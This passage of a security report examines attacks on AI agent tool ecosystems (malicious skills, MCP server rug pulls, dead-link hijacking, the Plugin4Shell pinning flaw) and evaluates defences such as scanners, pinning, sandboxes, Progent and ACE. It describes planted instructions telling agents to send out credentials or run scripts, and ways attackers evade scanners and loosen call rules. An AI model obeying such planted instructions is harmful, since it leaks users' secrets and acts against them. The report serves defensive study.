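The growth has since slowed, however, which makes review more realistic. Xiong and Zhang's counts imply that about 200 new listings appeared each day between 22 June and 14 July. At a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, skill-vetter's best result, reviewers would have about 13 false alarms a day, or two hours of work. If the rate on real skills were 45.8%, the share that SkillSpector advises against installing, they would have about 92 a day, enough work for roughly two full-time reviewers. A popular registry can afford to pay for either amount of work.

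### The case for scanning

Scanning costs so little that even a mediocre scanner can be worth running. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 could scan all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot for about $78. Using GPT-5.4 instead would cost about $34,000, and it did worse in their main test. Etteib and colleagues estimate that scanning twice as many skills with their two-stage method cost $34.

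At this price, a registry can remove the crudest attacks, including the mass-produced copies that make up most of the malicious skills found so far, so that attackers no longer benefit from uploading the same skill three hundred times.

A registry could also block skills automatically when a scanner with very few false alarms flags them as malicious, and send a more sensitive scanner's flags to a person for review. Koc and colleagues similarly treat SkillSpector's findings as advice, not as grounds for blocking a skill. The sensitive scanner's flags will usually be wrong, but this arrangement works as long as the reviewer has time to read them.

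The main weakness of scanning is that attackers can reword a malicious skill until it passes. Several of these scanners are open source, so anyone can run them privately to test each version. Guo and colleagues' generator revised attacks until they worked, not until they escaped detection, so even Sentry's 98.4% may overstate how well it would detect a determined attacker's skills.

Scanning could do harm if users took a pass as a promise of safety. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show which scanner and version produced each result, what the scanner inspected and whether any part of the check is unresolved, instead of only a single badge. A security team could use those details, but the bookkeeper probably couldn't. For him, it matters more that the registry doesn't show "Pass" beside a skill whose largest file no scanner has opened.

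## Provenance and changes after approval

A scanner's result applies only to the version of the files it examined. A bookkeeper may use an invoice tool for years, and its author can change it at any time. A harmful change made after a tool has been reviewed or approved is called a rug pull. The usual defence is provenance, which can stop many rug pulls but cannot show that a tool was safe to begin with.

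### What each measure proves

Suppose the programmer takes every available precaution with her invoice tool. The table shows what the bookkeeper can learn from each one.

| Measure | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified name | The publisher controls the account or domain on the listing | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Signature | Somebody with the programmer's private key signed this exact file | Whether a thief has the key, and anything outside the signed file |
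| Hash | Two copies of the tool are identical | Who wrote it and whether anybody reviewed it |
| Pinned version | The host installs only the approved version, if it enforces the pin | Anything the tool contacts or downloads later |
| Build attestation | A build service made the package from particular source code | Whether that source code is safe |
| Bill of materials | Which components the tool contains, if the list is complete | What the author's own code does |

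Several of these measures depend on the hash. To sign the tool, the programmer combines its hash with a private key that only she holds, and anybody can check the result with her public key. To pin it, the bookkeeper's host stores the hash of the version he approved and refuses any other version. The stored hash has to come from somebody he trusts, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace the tool and post the new hash beside it.

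Reviewers read source code, but users often install a package built from it, and an author could add something to the package that isn't in the source. A build attestation is a signed statement that links the package to a particular repository and version of the code. npm, the JavaScript registry that supplies many local MCP servers, creates attestations automatically for authors who use its "trusted publishing" system. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the author registers the repository that may publish the package, the build service issues a short-lived token for each build, and npm checks the token against the registration. The author no longer has to store a long-lived password that a thief could steal.

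An ordinary bill of materials lists a program's components, their versions and how they depend on one another. If a database library has a flaw, a company can use these lists to find which of its tools contain it. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, argue that a bill of materials for an MCP server should also record the server's descriptions and parameters, because they affect what the agent does. Their "semantic" bill of materials includes these, marks risky parameters such as recipients and web addresses, and notes whether each tool reads protected data or sends data out.

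Hao and Tan tested whether such records reveal six common mistakes by server developers. Using the records alone, they could check for four of them, including missing audit logs and unrestricted recipient fields, with an F1 score of 0.727. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) The other two mistakes let data flow from one tool into another, or from an image into a tool call, and finding them required logs of actual runs. These checks can help honest developers fix their servers, but they are less useful against a malicious developer, whose handler can do things that appear nowhere in the tool's description or parameters.

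### Why none of them proves good intent

The programmer could take exactly the same precautions if she were a thief and her handler sent a copy of every invoice to her own server. The account on the listing would still be hers, the signature would be valid and the hash would match. The build service would have made the package from her source code, the bill of materials would list the same ordinary libraries, and the pin would ensure that the bookkeeper always got the version that sends her his invoices.

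Somebody still has to read the code to discover the theft. The attestation shows that the reviewer is reading the same code the bookkeeper runs. Once a reviewer has found the theft, the signature helps the registry find and remove everything else the programmer signed with the same key.

Attackers can also use other people's signatures. In November 2026, the security company AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. The copies included the genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, which installed a program that steals data. The signature correctly identified the updater's source but didn't cover the malicious file.

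AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malicious files on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of other repositories, so the total mostly reflects copying rather than separate attacks. Another 20 were real developers' repositories that the attacker had changed with a stolen GitHub token. Those 20 would have passed a check of the publisher's account because the accounts were genuine. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same total, but that figure also comes from AIR.

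### How a tool changes while its file stays the same

A pin protects only the files it covers. If the invoice tool runs on the programmer's own server, the bookkeeper never receives the handler, so his host cannot pin it. The host can store a hash of the tool's name, description and parameters and warn him if any of them changes. That would catch the altered description in Microsoft's example of a service that checks bank details. But the programmer could rewrite the handler to keep a copy of every invoice without changing the definition, and the host would not detect it.

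A skill on the bookkeeper's own machine can have this problem too. For example, it might tell the agent to follow a setup guide at a web address. The skill's hash covers the address, but whoever controls the address can replace the guide without changing the hash.

A local MCP server can also change after approval through its software libraries. It may download the newest version of a library when it starts, even if its own code is pinned. The pin also has to cover those libraries and the libraries they depend on.

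### Updates that turned harmless tools into malicious ones

The postmark-mcp package is an early example of a rug pull in a real MCP server. It let agents send email through the Postmark email service, but Postmark hadn't published it. In September 2025, Koi reported that fifteen versions had been harmless and that version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied an outside address on every email the agent sent. The server's own code added the address, so the attack didn't require the model to misread anything.

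Postmark confirmed that the package wasn't its own. Koi reported about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organizations were affected, assuming that roughly a fifth of the downloads led to real use. That estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

Attackers later did the same thing to skills on a larger scale. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign that the security company Zenity had found on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers cloned existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies did nothing malicious until they had a substantial number of downloads, when the attackers added instructions for agents to collect and send out login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

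One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That total includes repeat installs, so a company whose test machines reinstall a skill every night could add hundreds to it each year. It may also include installs from before the change, and Zenity couldn't say how many people lost anything. Still, Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, which is some evidence that the finding was sound. People who had already installed them have to delete them by hand.

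Zenity also found that somebody had reserved hundreds of package names with empty packages, apparently for future attacks. A scanner has nothing to examine in an empty package, so a registry would have to detect the pattern of registrations instead.

### AIR's planted skill

AIR showed in June 2026 that an attacker can change what a skill does without updating the skill. Its researchers wrote a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they submitted it to a repository that already held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it a few days later, so it appeared under a popular repository's name. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

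The skill contained no malicious code. It told the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at a link to a domain that AIR owned. At first, visitors to that domain reached Google's real documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent could do.

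Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found that almost every instruction in the skill was one a careful author might write. The skill told the agent to trust the current documentation over its own memory, install whatever was missing, avoid bothering the user with technical details and never display the access key. This is sensible advice for new and changing software. Combined with a link to the wrong domain, however, these instructions also let AIR run its script without the user noticing. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to know that Stitch's real address is on Google's domain.

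Every scanner AIR tested marked the skill as safe because the dangerous page wasn't in the submitted folder they examined. Other evidence supports this part of the account. Hoppe traced the submission, its review and the file on GitHub, where the file was still available on 23 September. The Hacker News reports that Trail of Bits, another security company, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

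AIR is the only source for the claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them using the email addresses its script sent back. This method is reasonable, but outsiders can't inspect the records. The company was also about to launch its own managed skill marketplace. The experiment would still be worrying if the true number were only 2,600.

### Names and addresses that change hands

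A link in a skill can become dangerous even if the skill and the linked page were harmless when the author wrote the skill. Owners abandon projects, rename repositories, or let domains expire. A stranger who then claims the old name can control what agents download from it.

AIR reported the largest known example, which it calls SkillJacking, between June and September 2026. Its own researchers took over the skills, which were loading prompts and other material from dead links, by registering those links, as Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* explains. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that this affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents. It says the skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers", which makes the takeover sound criminal.

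Sequoia Capital is an investor in AIR, so it isn't an independent source for the 134,000 figure, though there is no obvious reason to doubt its account of who registered the links. Its claim that AIR "took control" of the agents seems too strong, because an attacker who controls a link controls an agent only if the agent uses the skill, follows the link and obeys what it finds there. The figure is better read as an estimate of how many agents were exposed, an average of about 145 per skill.

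There is evidence of the underlying weakness beyond AIR's figures. Skill indexes have pointed to seven abandoned repositories that strangers could have claimed. This affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installs.

npm's build attestations turned out to have a related flaw. When an author set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name and ignored its permanent identification number until the first successful publication. If the author abandoned the name before then, somebody else could claim it and publish new versions of the package. Golan Myers of Bloom Security, the company that found the flaw, compared this to a lock that goes by a house's address, so that the next person to move in gets the key. The attacker's package could even have come with a valid attestation, since it really would have come from the registered name.

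The flaw exposed over 1,500 packages, and Bloom Security reported it to GitHub, which owns npm, on 6 June 2026. In October, GitHub began cancelling new trusted-publishing setups that aren't used within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News. The first successful publication now ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. This is a good fix, and it shows that an attestation is only as reliable as the identity it refers to.

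A publisher's name on a registry can mislead users even without a takeover. Many registries put the publisher's name, or scope, before the tool's name, as in `@acme/invoices`. Scope squatting means registering a scope that users will associate with somebody else. On 22 June, Underhill (2026) warned of this practice on ClawHub in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. If a squatter registered `@acme`, the bookkeeper would assume that `@acme/invoices` came from Acme, and the squatter's signature would confirm only that the squatter had published it. A registry can prevent this by requiring proof that the publisher controls Acme's domain, much as the MCP Registry does for names based on domains.

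### Plugin4Shell and the check that was missing

Pinning is the standard defense against rug pulls, so a flaw in pinning is serious. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google) installed pinned plugins.

A marketplace pins a plugin by listing the hash of one reviewed version of its code. Each agent requested that version from the plugin's repository but never checked that it had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) compares the pin to a serial number on a delivery note that nobody checks against the parcel. Someone who controlled the repository could make it return different code, which the agent would install and report as the pinned version.

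The missing check is simple:

*install only if the hash of the version actually received = the pinned hash*

In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent checks the version now on disk and stops if it doesn't match the pin. The marketplace can't do this check because the substitution happens after the marketplace has supplied the correct hash.

An attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns malicious, somebody steals the maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. The attack would then require no action from the user if the agent updated its plugins automatically, which Sakis says is the default in Claude Code and Codex.

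Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. The table shows the status at that date.

| Product | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed it to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's public list of changes names the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
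| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | AIR knew of none, and Digital Matters found none in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

The Codex entry is the best independent confirmation of the flaw, because OpenAI had no reason to add a check that already existed. Anthropic fixed its product faster but did not indicate in the release notes that the update mattered for security. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track vulnerabilities. A security team that relies on these numbers to decide what to update would have missed the flaw.

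According to Sakis, GitHub responded that its hosting service already blocks the kind of name the attack requires. That protects Copilot users whose plugins are on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. According to AIR, the block doesn't protect Gemini CLI, which has a slightly different version of the flaw. GitHub's documentation had described pinned installs as immune to this sort of change, so customers had good reason to expect the agent to enforce the pin.

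AIR wrote "millions of agents affected" in its headline. That number is plausible for people who used the four products, but not for victims, since nobody had reported an actual attack by 21 September. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because AIR had described the 925 skills with dead links earlier the same year.

### What would have stopped each case

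No single measure would have stopped all of these attacks and demonstrations.

| Case | What would have stopped it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | A pin to one of the harmless versions | A signature or attestation from the same author |
| AIR's planted skill | A pin that also covered the linked instructions | A pin on the skill's folder alone |
| The 925 skills with dead links | Hashes for everything the skills loaded from elsewhere | A hash of the skill alone |
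| Scope squatting on ClawHub | Proof that the publisher controls the name | A signature from the squatter |
| Zenity's cloned skills | A pin for people who installed the clean version | A hash of the malicious version |
| Plugin4Shell | Comparing the code received with the pin | A pin that the agent doesn't check |
| TrojanPony | A review of every file in the folder | The valid signature on the updater |

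A verified name might also have helped against postmark-mcp and the cloned skills, but only if users had noticed, for example, that an email tool's publisher wasn't Postmark, and had cared enough to stop. A pin is more dependable because it needs no attention from the user after the first approval. But it can't help people who first install a tool after it has turned malicious. They need a reviewer who has approved a particular version.

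A pin that covers linked instructions is harder to maintain than one that covers a folder. Documentation changes often, and a strict hash check would fail whenever an honest author corrected a spelling mistake. The author could instead put a copy of the documentation in the skill, where a reviewer would see it and the pin would cover it. The copy would go out of date, which is a real drawback for a young product like Stitch, but an agent that reads last month's documentation is safer than one that follows any installation instructions it finds on a stranger's page.

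Four of the seven cases in the table come from AIR, which sells products that block unsafe add-ons. AIR says in its write-up of Plugin4Shell that customers of two of those products were unaffected. Because AIR has an interest in alarming people, there is reason to distrust its counts of affected agents, which outsiders can't check. The mechanisms it describes are more credible, since other people have found the planted skill on GitHub and the new check in Codex.

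### The cost of pinning

Pinning blocks good updates along with bad ones. If the programmer discovers that her handler pastes the invoice number straight into a database query, she can publish a fix the same day, but a bookkeeper with a pinned copy keeps the flaw until somebody approves the new version.

Plugin4Shell is an example. The fix for Claude Code arrived three months before AIR published the flaw, and automatic updates had probably delivered it to most users by then. Sakis points out that people who had switched off updates, or kept an old version because it worked, still needed to check whether they had the fix. A company that had kept its agent on a fixed version for safety could therefore have been running one that didn't enforce the pins on its plugins.

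A rough calculation can show when pinning is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the tool's author, or somebody who has stolen the author's account, releases a malicious update. A user with automatic updates would install it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year of a serious flaw that needs a fix, and that attackers exploit an unfixed copy with a probability of 0.1% per day. For a user who pins the tool and reviews each update before installing it,

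*yearly risk from delay = 10% × 0.1% × days of delay*

With a delay of 30 days, the risk from pinning is 0.3%, well below the 1% from automatic updates. The two risks are equal at 100 days, and at 180 days the risk from pinning is 1.8%, so pinning has made the user less safe. All these inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the review catches every malicious update, so the exact break-even point means little. But the risk from pinning grows with every day of delay, so pinning is a good defence only if somebody keeps reviewing updates.

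The outdated libraries in many Chrome extensions suggest that often nobody will update a pinned tool. The bookkeeper has no reason to revisit the pin while the tool works, and he couldn't judge a new version if he did. Pinning therefore suits a company with a security team, or a registry that reviews updates for everyone, much better than it suits him.

A short waiting period is a reasonable compromise for people without a reviewer. The host could hold ordinary updates for a week or two to give researchers time to find malicious ones. It could install urgent security fixes sooner, but the registry or another reviewer would have to decide quickly which updates are urgent, because an attacker would label his own update a security fix.

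With a remote tool, the bookkeeper has no such choice. The programmer can repair the database flaw on her server and protect every user within minutes, including those who never update anything. She can also start copying invoices just as quickly, and his host would have no changed file to detect.

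## Trials of containment and curation

The bookkeeper can't judge whether an invoice tool is safe, and he can't rely on a scanner or a signature to find out. He can still assume that some of his tools are unsafe and limit what all of them can do. This is called containment, and researchers have built and tested several systems for it. He can also rely on curation, choosing only from a directory whose owner has checked each tool.

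### A container around the handler

The sandbox is the most familiar kind of containment. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents one for local MCP servers, which otherwise run with all of the user's permissions. Each server comes with a manifest, a file in which the author lists the capabilities the server needs. There are 18 to choose from, such as reading files, running commands or making outgoing connections, and most are adapted from Android's permissions.

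When the server first runs, the user narrows each general capability to a specific permission, such as reading one folder or connecting to one address. The invoice tool would get permission to connect to the accounting service's address and nothing else.

AgentBound then starts the server in a container with only those permissions. Only the permitted folders on the disk appear inside the container. AgentBound also looks up the IP addresses of the permitted sites and sets the container's firewall to block outgoing traffic to any other address.

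A firewall that allows connections only to listed addresses can stop an attack that a reviewer would easily miss. Bühler and colleagues describe a fake Google Maps server whose code assembles the attacker's address from a list of numbers, so the address never appears in readable form. The firewall drops the connection without analyzing the code, because the address isn't on the allowed list.

However, the container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, because installation needs the network. Most malicious Python packages attack during installation, so an attacker could use those few seconds to send out any data the container already holds. Installing the package in a separate, empty container would be safer.

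Writing manifests seems cheap enough. The researchers had language models draft them for 296 popular servers, at about 17 cents each, and sent 96 to the servers' developers. Those who replied said that the 18 capabilities covered everything their servers needed and that 80.9% of the manifests were correct as written. Errors in the rest could break a tool by omitting a capability it needs or help an attacker by granting too much.

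The researchers also ran several malicious servers, some of which they had written themselves. AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds of delay on average. Such a short delay is good evidence that speed is no reason to leave out a sandbox. The test is weaker evidence that AgentBound would stop an attacker who has studied it, because the servers represented known types of attack.

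Any such container cannot prevent two kinds of harm. If the invoice tool runs on its author's own machine, the bookkeeper's host has no process to confine. The bookkeeper can only limit what the login he gives the tool can do. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes one way to do this, giving each tool a short-lived token that permits, for example, only reading. A container also cannot stop a poisoned description from redirecting the bookkeeper's email, because the email tool is allowed to contact the mail server.

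### A separate model for each tool

A poisoned description of an invoice tool can affect an email tool because one model reads the descriptions of all the tools. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each tool its own copy of the model, running in its own process, so the model that operates the email tool never loads the invoice tool's description.

Tools still have to work together, so a central hub connects them. The hub reads the user's request and plans which tools to use. If the email tool needs an invoice, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format. Ordinary code, with no language model, checks the format and passes the request on after the user agrees. If a tool's request doesn't fit the hub's plan, the permission prompt includes a warning.

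Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 1,598 attacks, most of them from the InjecAgent benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, while with isolation, 7.6% reached a permission box, always with a warning. The success rate would be zero for a user who heeds warnings and at most 7.6% for one who clicks yes to everything, as many people do. The warning's usefulness also depends on how rarely it appears on honest requests, which a test made up of attacks can't measure.

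Isolation didn't reduce the number of tasks the system completed correctly, but it took more time and money:

| Type of request | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One tool | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several tools | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several tools sharing data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

The researchers emphasize that the delay was under 30% for three-quarters of the 103 requests. But 42 of those requests used no tools, and the delay was worst for requests that combined tools. In a sample of the requests, the system also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Models have become far cheaper since, so the extra cost is probably a smaller obstacle now than the delay.

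A year later, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) presented three attacks designed specifically for IsolateGPT, unlike those in the benchmark, and all three worked. The attacks involved two tools that quote taxi fares, one of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious tool's description included an instruction for the hub's planner to leave out the competing tool, so the user saw only one fare. In the other two, the malicious tool returned text that made the system stop early in one case and report an inflated fare for the competitor in the other.

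These were demonstrations, so they give no success rate, but they show a limit of the isolation. The hub's own model still reads every tool's description and output, so an attacker who can't reach the other tools directly can try to manipulate that model through this text.

### Rules that the model cannot change

Another approach is to check what the model tries to do rather than prevent it from being deceived. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools that compares each call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. For example, a rule might let the agent send email only to one address. The program blocks any call that matches no rule.

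Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. It writes the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside data. If something the agent reads later changes what the task requires, the model can propose new rules. An attacker can influence those proposals by hiding text in an email or a web page.

To deal with this, Progent treats tighter rules differently from looser ones. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, the program accepts a new policy *P′* automatically only when

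*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, which is a program that can settle such logical questions exactly, does the comparison. Narrowing "email anyone" to "email this customer" goes through without a prompt. Adding permission to delete files needs approval. The model can be fooled into asking for more, but it can't grant the request itself.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the data agents read, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, but Progent also reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

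In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every request for looser rules, to imitate a careless user. Careful human review reduced the AgentDojo rate to zero. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a real user would see few prompts and might read them.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against attackers who knew about it. Some attacks injected text instructing the model to update the rules and allow every tool, and an automated system searched for better wordings. They report that these attacks raised the success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval. These tests provide better evidence than a fixed set of attacks, although three kinds of attack are still a small sample of what a determined attacker might try.

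*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and malicious text in a tool's result may cause the rules to be loosened. The solver prevents the second problem only if someone refuses the bad requests it catches.

### The invoice tool under Progent

Suppose the bookkeeper gives his agent a customer's address and asks it to look up invoice 2026-0417 and email the customer about it. The invoice tool comes from an attacker, and its description includes a false rule that all email about invoices must go to a different address. Progent drafts two rules from the bookkeeper's request. One allows `find_invoice` with that invoice number, and the other allows `send_email` with the customer's address as the only recipient.

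| Call the agent attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| `find_invoice`, with number 2026-0417 | Allowed |
| `send_email`, to the attacker's address | Blocked, and the agent receives an error message |
| `send_email`, to the customer's address | Allowed |

The attacker doesn't get the email, and the bookkeeper still gets his work done. But suppose the handler also reports that the invoice is sixty days overdue, when the customer paid it last week. The agent puts this in the email and sends it to the right person. The rules allow every call, but the bookkeeper has accused a good customer of not paying. Progent checks only what the agent does with its tools, so it doesn't catch false answers from them. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from its scope, along with attacks that get an agent to favour one valid product over another.

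This example also assumes that the rules are correct. The model that drafts them reads the list of tools, which Progent trusts. A sufficiently effective poisoned description could lead the model to include the attacker's address in the rule. The 1.0% figure doesn't cover this case because AgentDojo's attacks are placed in data, not in tool descriptions.

As a partial remedy, Progent also accepts fixed rules, which take priority over anything the model drafts. The bookkeeper's firm could forbid email to any address outside its customer list, and no description could change that. Somebody at the firm would have to write the rule and keep the list up to date, which is ordinary office work.

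### Plans made before any tool is read

ACE, the system that Li and colleagues built after breaking IsolateGPT, keeps descriptions away from the planner altogether. A model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for it, using imaginary tools that it makes up as it goes. For the bookkeeper's request, the program might look like this:

```python
def main():
    invoice: str = InvoiceLookup(number="2026-0417")
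    EmailSender(to="accounts@customer.example", text=invoice)
```

ACE then matches each imaginary tool to an installed one. It considers each possible match separately, so one tool's description can't bias the choice against another tool. If several complete plans would work, ACE chooses the one that needs the fewest privileges. Finally, it runs each tool in its own container and passes the results along as plain data. No planning model reads the results, so none can follow an instruction hidden in, for example, an invoice.

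Before running the program, ACE also checks where information would go. This is information-flow control, a technique much older than language models. The user gives each source of data and each tool a label, and a set of rules says which labels may flow to which:

*data labelled a may go to a tool labelled b only if a ⊑ b*

Here ⊑ means "may flow to". In the researchers' example, a program loads bank details, labelled financial, and passes them to an email tool cleared only for personal data. ACE traces the data, finds the violation and refuses to run the program. The check follows data through several steps, so an attacker couldn't evade it by having a harmless tool reformat the bank details first.

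CaMeL, a related system, also takes the plan from the user's request and runs it in a special interpreter that restricts where data can go. FIDES, another related system, labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and tracks those labels while the agent works. Shi and colleagues, whose own system competes with both, point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how many tasks it completes, and that FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance.

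ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent. This follows almost directly from its design, because the attacks hide instructions in tool output and ACE never shows that output to a model that could act on it. The three attacks that the researchers had designed for IsolateGPT also failed, but an attacker targeting ACE would more likely write a tool description that gets matched to `InvoiceLookup` and then return false invoices.

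ACE's security makes it much less useful. It completed 75.2% of the tasks with the best combination of models and 47.2% with GPT-4o in both roles. Most failures came from the matching step, where the system didn't connect an imaginary tool to the right installed one. Better models would probably reduce these failures, but they wouldn't help with requests whose steps depend on something the agent has yet to read. If the bookkeeper says "do what's on the list Maria emailed me", a planner that can't see the email can plan very little. Progent can handle such a request, but only by letting untrusted text influence its rules.

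The designs also protect the bookkeeper from different things. The table assumes that somebody has configured each system correctly.

| What the malicious tool does | Sandbox (AgentBound) | Isolation (IsolateGPT) | Call rules (Progent) | Flow control (ACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its local handler opens the payroll | Blocked | Depends on the process's permissions | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Its description redirects an email | Not blocked | Blocked or flagged | Blocked | Blocked |
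| Its remote server keeps each invoice number it receives | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| It returns a false due date | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

A sandbox and a set of call rules complement each other because the sandbox limits the tool's code and the rules limit the agent. Neither requires redesigning the agent. A host's maker who could add only two protections should probably choose these. The bookkeeper still needs a second source, such as the accounting package's own screen, to catch a false due date.

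### Warnings for honest but flawed tools

All of these systems were built with attackers in mind, but many tools are dangerous only because their developers made a mistake. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Progent's) introduces SpellSmith, a method that tries to protect such tools by rewriting their descriptions.

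The researchers first collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In 43 of them, outside input reached a sensitive operation without a proper check, as when the invoice tool pastes an invoice number straight into a database query. Repairs took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Four of the 41 repairs they examined didn't fully work. The unrepaired flaws had been public for 92 days on average.

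SpellSmith adds warnings to tool descriptions without changing the server's code. A model predicts what could go wrong from a tool's name, description and parameters, then writes the warning. For the invoice tool, the warning would say that the tool queries a database, that the invoice number may come from an untrusted source, and that the agent should refuse anything that doesn't look like an invoice number. A second step prompts the model to reconsider each call before making it.

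The test used 792 malicious prompts against GPT-4o:

| Description | Attacks that succeeded at least once | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning about such flaws | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Specific warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.1% | 0.1% |

With both the warning and the second look in place, only one of the 792 attacks worked. The second look alone did better than any warning alone. A warning about the wrong flaw did nearly as well as one about the right flaw, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general. Since every prompt was malicious, the test didn't measure how many honest requests a more cautious model would refuse. It might, for example, refuse a bookkeeper's request because the invoice numbers contain slashes and apostrophes.

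Like tool poisoning, the method relies on the model following a description. It is therefore useless against a malicious author, and Shi and colleagues assume that the server's author is honest. A warning also can't protect a remote server from an attacker who contacts it without going through the agent. The warning is still a sensible stopgap for the weeks before a repair, and a host or registry could add it without waiting for the author.

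### What containment takes for granted

Several of these defences assume that somebody has already checked the tools. IsolateGPT assumes that reviewers have examined each tool's stated functions before the tool enters the store. Progent assumes that the list of tools is trustworthy, and SpellSmith assumes the same of the tools' authors.

Most of the attacks that got past Progent on Agent Security Bench used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When the researchers used such knowledge to write the rules by hand, no attacks succeeded. A curated directory can provide this knowledge to people who can't gather it themselves.

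The trials are also short. Each attack takes place within one request, while a rug pull may come a year after installation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no defences against attacks on the tool ecosystem that build up across sessions, and no benchmark that tests for them. Chen and colleagues likewise found little research on revoking a capability once an agent has it. A directory's owner can at least remove a tool, and short-lived credentials would make removal more effective because the tool's access would soon expire.

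### What a directory has to check

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Docker run directories of tools. A company choosing one can compare them on four rules, and earlier failures suggest what each rule should require.

| Rule | What it should require | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof that the publisher controls the name on the listing | Researchers published Alexa skills under Samsung's name |
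| Review | Reading the description, the code and any instructions the tool links to | A popular skill collection accepted AIR's planted skill |
| Changes | A new review whenever the description, code or linked material changes | An Alexa skill began asking for phone numbers after approval |
| Removal | A way to disable copies that people have already installed | Users had to delete the cloned skills from skills.sh by hand |

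Remote servers make the rule about changes the hardest to enforce. A directory could run these servers itself, as Iqbal and colleagues proposed for ChatGPT plugins. That would work for the programmer's small invoice tool, but an accounting company is unlikely to hand over the system that holds its customers' books.

A directory could also require a permissions manifest like AgentBound's and have reviewers check it. The host would enforce the approved permissions, so the review would still be useful after it ended.

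### The dispute over openness

The best argument for a curated directory is that it is small enough for people to review every tool. At two hours per tool, one full-time reviewer could check a thousand tools in about a year, but not the tens of thousands of skills on ClawHub. A short list is also easier to use. A bookkeeper doesn't want to compare forty invoice tools and would probably be happy with one that works.

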